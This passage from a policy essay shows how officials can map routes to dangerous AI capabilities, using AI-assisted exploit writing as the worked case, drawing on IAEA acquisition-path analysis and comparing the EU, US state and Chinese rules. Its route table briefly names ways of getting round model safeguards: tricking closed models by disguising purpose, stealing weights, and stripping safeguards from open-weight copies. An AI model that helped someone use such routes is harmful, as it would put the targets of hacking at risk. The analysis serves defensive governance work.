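People therefore have to start work on slow defences before the capability exists. If a vaccine factory takes 36 months to build and the buffer lasts 6, construction must begin 30 months before any model has the capability. Forecasts that far ahead will often be wrong. In 2025, Toner believed the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, but the laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from models of that period. A government that had stockpiled protective equipment in response to her warning could still use the equipment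 in the next influenza pandemic.

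## How can policymakers find the gaps and choose instruments?

To prepare before a capability spreads, governments need to know which routes to it are open and which of those their rules already cover. An official can work this out in five steps.

1. Name the harm precisely. "AI-enabled hacking" is too broad to check. "A criminal group with one competent programmer breaks into thousands of companies through a published flaw" is specific enough.
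2. List every route to the capability, and who has the money, skill and time to use each one.
3. Note which instrument covers each route and how well. A rule covers a route well only if it applies to the people on it, someone would notice a breach, and someone could act in time.
4. Look for steps that several routes share.
5. Find the cheapest route still open to each kind of actor.

If a proposed rule leaves the cheapest route unchanged, it will do little to stop the people who use that route. The official should then look for the cheapest route again as if the new rule were in force, since people may switch to another one. It also helps to give a separate team the draft rule and a description of the harm, and ask them to find a way around the rule, because the people who wrote it are likely to overlook the same routes twice.

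### How nuclear inspectors list the routes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses a similar procedure called acquisition path analysis. The agency used to plan its inspections around each facility's characteristics. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), it has increasingly planned them around the state as a whole.

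The IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach* describes the method. Analysts identify the plausible paths by which a state could acquire material for a nuclear weapon, such as diverting it from a declared plant or making it in a hidden one. They set objectives for detecting the steps along each path, then choose inspection measures that meet those objectives and that the state's safeguards agreement allows. By the end of 2022, the agency had prepared plans of this kind for 133 states.

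*Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* describes a more formal version, in which analysts model the state's nuclear capabilities as a network, rank all the plausible paths through it, and then assess the state's options for cheating or complying. The ranking can be wrong because analysts have to estimate how long each path would take, and their estimates may reflect what they already think of the state.

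The agency also has software for this work, called Pathfinder, which Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues describe. Inspectors set a coverage goal for a whole path and then give each step a performance target that helps to meet it. Suppose they want at least a 50 percent chance of detecting a state that follows a path with three steps. If they detect each step independently with probability d, they need

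1 − (1 − d)^3 = 0.5

which gives a d of about 0.21. They can therefore meet the goal with fairly weak detection at each step. If two paths share a step, better detection there helps to cover both.

Under most AI rules, regulators still examine one model at a time, much as the inspectors once planned for one facility at a time. A regulator could check every model that American companies declare and still miss a capability that had become available elsewhere.

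### Where the comparison with computing power fails

Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium. Both are hard to produce and have peaceful and dangerous uses, and officials can measure the quality of both. Chips are easier to control in one way, because a single company dominates some steps in making them, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

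But inspectors rely heavily on radioactivity to find and measure nuclear material, and chips give off none, so they are harder to detect at a border. A chip also resembles a centrifuge more than it resembles uranium, because it does the processing and is reusable.

The most serious difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that developers can publish a model's weights. States that obtained information about nuclear weapon design have often still failed to build a weapon. But someone who downloads a model's weights can skip the most expensive part of making the model, much as if they could copy enriched uranium.

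The actors also differ. The IAEA deals with governments that have agreed to inspections, but a criminal who downloads a model has made no such agreement. Policymakers can still borrow the inspectors' method of listing paths, but they can't assume that every path to an AI capability depends on a scarce material.

### Whom the current rules reach

Of the main rules on advanced AI in Europe and the United States, the EU's AI Act has the widest reach. It applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere, and its heavier duties begin at 10^25 operations. Gomes adds that the European Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 operations as a sign that a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code of Practice calls for developers of both open and closed models to take safety measures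 before release, and acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor afterwards.

A model of GLM-5.3's size could fall above or below the threshold of 10^25 operations. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter the model uses on each token. A 700-billion-parameter model trained on 30 trillion tokens would therefore need about 7 × 10^24 operations if it used 40 billion parameters per token, and about 1.3 × 10^26 if it used all 700 billion.

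California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes its fullest duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes both as transparency laws that require frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. A company could comply with such a law and still publish a model that writes exploits.

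In September 2026 President Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

| Instrument | Developers it reaches | Foreign open-weight models | Small specialised models |
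|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Duties on the developer if it offers the model there | Mostly outside the rules for general-purpose models |
| California's SB 53 | Those that train models above 10^26 operations | Only above that threshold, and hard to enforce abroad | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, from January 2027 | Hard to enforce abroad | No |
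| White House accord | Six American signatories | No | Only if a signatory makes them and applies the accord to them |

Like the other two state laws, Illinois's SB 315 is hard to enforce abroad. A state can penalise a company that does business within its borders, but it has little power over a developer in another country.

People who alter an open model also mostly escape a provider's duties. Gomes explains that the EU's guidelines impose those duties on them only if the modification is significant. Removing a model's safeguards takes too little computation to count as significant.

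China's own rules may matter more for Chinese open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover both open and closed models, although they mainly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights. In *GPS-BENCH*, a collection of policy records for testing automated policy analysis, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) count thirteen firms that registered under those measures or waited for security clearance before a launch. The Chinese government can therefore influence Z.ai's releases in a way that no American state can, though it has not used these measures mainly to restrict hacking abilities.

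### The worked table for AI-assisted hacking

Suppose the capability is turning a published software flaw into a working exploit, with the model doing most of the work. The actor is a criminal group with one competent programmer and a few thousand dollars.

| Route | Could this group use it? | What covers it | How well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick a leading closed model | Yes, if it can disguise its purpose | The company's safeguards and monitoring; EU duties; American transparency laws | Fairly well, since the company can close the account |
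| Misuse a vetted customer's access | Only with an insider or stolen credentials | The company's identity checks and contracts | Fairly well |
| Steal a closed model's weights | Probably not | The company's security; EU security duties | Fairly well, until a theft succeeds |
| Train a comparable general model | No | Compute thresholds; chip controls | Well enough against this group, which can't afford it |
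| Download GLM-5.3 | Yes | Any EU duties on Z.ai; Chinese rules | Poorly, and not at all after the download |
| Download a copy that someone has altered | Yes | EU rules for large modifications only | Hardly at all |
| Build a small specialised model | Possibly, with suitable data | None of the AI rules above | Not at all |

The last three rows are governance gaps if the routes are feasible, and the two download routes clearly are feasible. Ordinary laws against hacking apply whichever model the group uses, but police usually enforce them after a break-in, and the attacker may be in another country.

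The downloaded model is also cheap to use. If the group can match the $20.40 exploit that Anthropic's researchers built with GLM-5.3-Flash, it would need little more than $20 and some of its programmer's time, however strict the rules on American models become. Faster patching would help against all seven routes, because each needs a target that has not installed the patch.

The table changes for a harder capability. Only closed models completed Hacktron's php2shell task, so judging by that one test, the download routes were not yet feasible in October. The remaining routes ran mostly through a few American companies, which existing rules cover. An official who used one table for all hacking capabilities would either dismiss those rules as useless or trust them too much.

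### Weak and targeted repairs

Once officials have found a gap, they can easily choose a repair that strengthens the wrong part of the rule. Le and colleagues provide a way to think about this in the appendix to their paper, which describes an earlier version of their system. They score how well a policy closes a path by multiplying six factors:

C = r × a × v × e × t × h

The factors are the policy's relevance (r), its coverage of the necessary actors (a), verification (v), enforcement (e), timeliness (t) and ability to contain or reverse the spread (h). Because the formula multiplies them, one factor near zero leaves the path open even if the others are high.

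Suppose a country requires its cloud companies to report large training runs, but most risky developers could rent machines abroad. With invented values of 0.1 for coverage and 0.8 for every other factor, the rule scores 0.033. Raising enforcement to 1 would increase the score only to 0.041, while raising coverage to 0.6 would increase it to 0.197. Le and colleagues stress that the score is not a probability.

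| Policy | What is missing | Weak repair | Targeted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic cloud companies report large training runs | Coverage of machines abroad | Higher domestic penalties | Reporting agreements with other countries, or identity checks that follow the developer abroad |
| Developers report serious incidents | Authority to act on a report | More reporting templates | Power to pause the system |
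| A developer tests a model and then publishes it | A way to contain the copies | Monitoring the developer's own service | Staged release, or withholding dangerous weights |
| Countries promise restraint | A way to check each other | More voluntary declarations | Inspections or monitoring of compute |

The table illustrates the distinction but is not evidence that the targeted repairs work. Le and colleagues coded the 57 cases behind it by hand and found it hardest to identify the factor that most needs repair. For eight past failures, such as the 2008 financial crisis, their diagnoses agreed with official inquiries on four. On 26 AI incidents, their choice of factor matched a separately derived label only about 19 percent of the time. They describe the repairs as advisory, have not yet obtained expert reviews, and do not present the earlier system as a result of the new paper.

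### Matching instruments to patterns

The list of routes usually suggests what kind of instrument to try first.

| Pattern | Example | Instrument to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few routes with a common input | Training the strongest general models | Control of the input | People need less of the input each year |
| Many routes with a shared step | Biological weapons | Control of that step, such as DNA screening | Suppliers that do not take part |
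| Many routes and no shared step that officials can easily guard | Exploiting published flaws | Support for defence | Millions of people may have to act |
| Several actors, any one of whom could release the capability | The hardest hacking, while only a few companies have it | Uniform duties and international agreement | The least careful actor decides the result |

A capability can move from one pattern to another, as the ability to write browser exploits did when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Before officials spend years building an institution around the present pattern, they should ask how long it will last.

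**Uniform duties.** If one release is enough to spread a capability, preventing its spread depends on everyone who could release it. Suppose ten developers each have a dangerous model. Eight each have a 95 percent chance of withholding it for a year, and the other two each have a 50 percent chance. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten withhold it is 17 percent. A law that made the eight careful developers perfectly reliable would raise this to only 25 percent. Bringing the other two up to 95 percent instead would raise it to 60 percent.

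The White House accord resembles the less effective of these measures to the extent that its signatories are already more careful than other developers. It could still reduce accidents and thefts at those companies, and it might give the United States a standard to offer other countries. But bringing in one more developer that might release open-weight models would do more to address those releases than adding detail to the accord.

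**Rules on organisations.** A duty on a company can cover models it never releases and specialised models below a compute threshold, and it can still apply after a model changes. Goemans and colleagues note that future models may keep learning after release, so a model that was safe when tested could later become unsafe. A test before release would miss that change, but a company with a continuing duty would have to look for it. Such duties suit pathways that run through established businesses, but not those that rely on open-weight copies.

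**International agreement.** No single country governs all ten developers in the example, so an agreement may be the only way to reach the last two. Such agreements have been hard to obtain. Özcan and colleagues report that 64 signatories at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 endorsed a declaration that supported open-source AI for the public but did not address the particular risks of advanced models. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

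Gomes proposes a body with functions like the IAEA's. When the IAEA finds something suspicious, by default it first asks the state to explain. It can then request more information, repeat its measurements or ask for special access. A similar graduated process could help AI inspectors, because an unusual pattern of computation often has an innocent cause.

States will also want to protect their secrets. Sastry and colleagues describe nuclear "information barriers", which let inspectors confirm that a warhead meets the terms of an agreement without learning its design. A similar method might one day let a regulator check whether a computation followed the rules without revealing anything else about it.

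An agreement on releases could start before that technology is ready. Governments could agree that developers will delay publishing any model that passes a shared hacking test, and will warn software makers in the meantime. Inspectors could notice most breaches without access to a data centre, because anyone can see when a model is published. But they would notice only after the weights were out, and a developer could falsely claim that someone had leaked them. The agreement would therefore work best between governments that expect to lose something by breaking it, such as early warning of flaws in their own software.

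Officials need to know when any model reaches a dangerous level, whoever made it. A public body could run the same tests on closed, open-weight and specialised models, with and without better tools, and record when each kind of actor could first do a task. AISI and CAISI already do part of this for hacking. The results would show when a row in the table had become a gap, and a result agreed in advance could trigger funding for repairs or a review of access rules.

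Winter and Bullock want governments to focus for now on gathering information, hiring experts and preparing flexible legal powers, and to avoid heavy regulation until the need is clear. They warn that regulators who act early often misjudge a technology. The United States regulated home audio taping in 1992, for example, and the personal computer soon made most of that law obsolete. They also think a treaty against advanced AI development has no realistic chance in the near future, so even its supporters should back these more modest preparations.

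Winter and Bullock's argument is strong for dangers that nobody yet understands. It is weaker for a capability whose last barrier is a single developer's decision to publish, because a government that waits for clear evidence may get that evidence from the release. They also say governments should spend almost without limit on preparation. Even if money is plentiful, skilled testers and ministers' attention are scarce, so officials still have to choose which capabilities to track.

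When anyone can already use a capability, the best remaining option is often to **support defence** so that the capability does less harm. For published software flaws, governments could pay people to check reports, write fixes for open-source software and help hospitals or small utilities install them. They could do this without agreement from Z.ai or the Chinese government.

### What wide coverage costs

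Rules that cover all three uncovered rows would require steeply more monitoring as they reach smaller users. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renting enough computing power for 10^26 operations cost at least $100 million. Identity checks on buyers of that size affect only large companies. To catch a $20 exploit, a cloud company would have to monitor purchases about five million times smaller. It would still miss people who used their own computers, unless the government monitored those too.

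This makes surveillance a poor way to close the download routes, since the vast majority of people watched would be students, businesses and hobbyists. Sastry and colleagues prefer controls limited to large-scale AI computing, which can leave nearly all computing unaffected. They estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were data-centre AI chips.

Researchers would bear much of the burden of rules on small models. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them adapted from others. Even a $1,000 safety test for each would cost more than $2 billion in total, mostly for models that pose no particular danger. A rule could instead cover only models trained for hacking or on sensitive biological data, but officials would then depend on developers to describe the training honestly.

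Established companies may gain from broad rules. A compliance cost of $2 million a year would be 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20 percent for one that earns $10 million. California's revenue threshold protects small companies from this burden, but a small company can also publish a dangerous model. Governments might cover such companies more fairly by providing free testing to any developer whose model does well on a short screening test.

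Gomes warns that restrictions drive users to unmonitored tools. He suggests that governments could keep more users on monitored cloud services by subsidising access, though he accepts that people who want to evade oversight would still leave. The subsidy would spare defenders some of the burden of a rule aimed at others, but it would not stop the criminal group in the worked table.

Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments impose controls in advance only for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, and review those controls at least once a year. The reviews should look for gaps to fill and also for rules to remove, such as restrictions on tasks that open models already do as well as closed ones.
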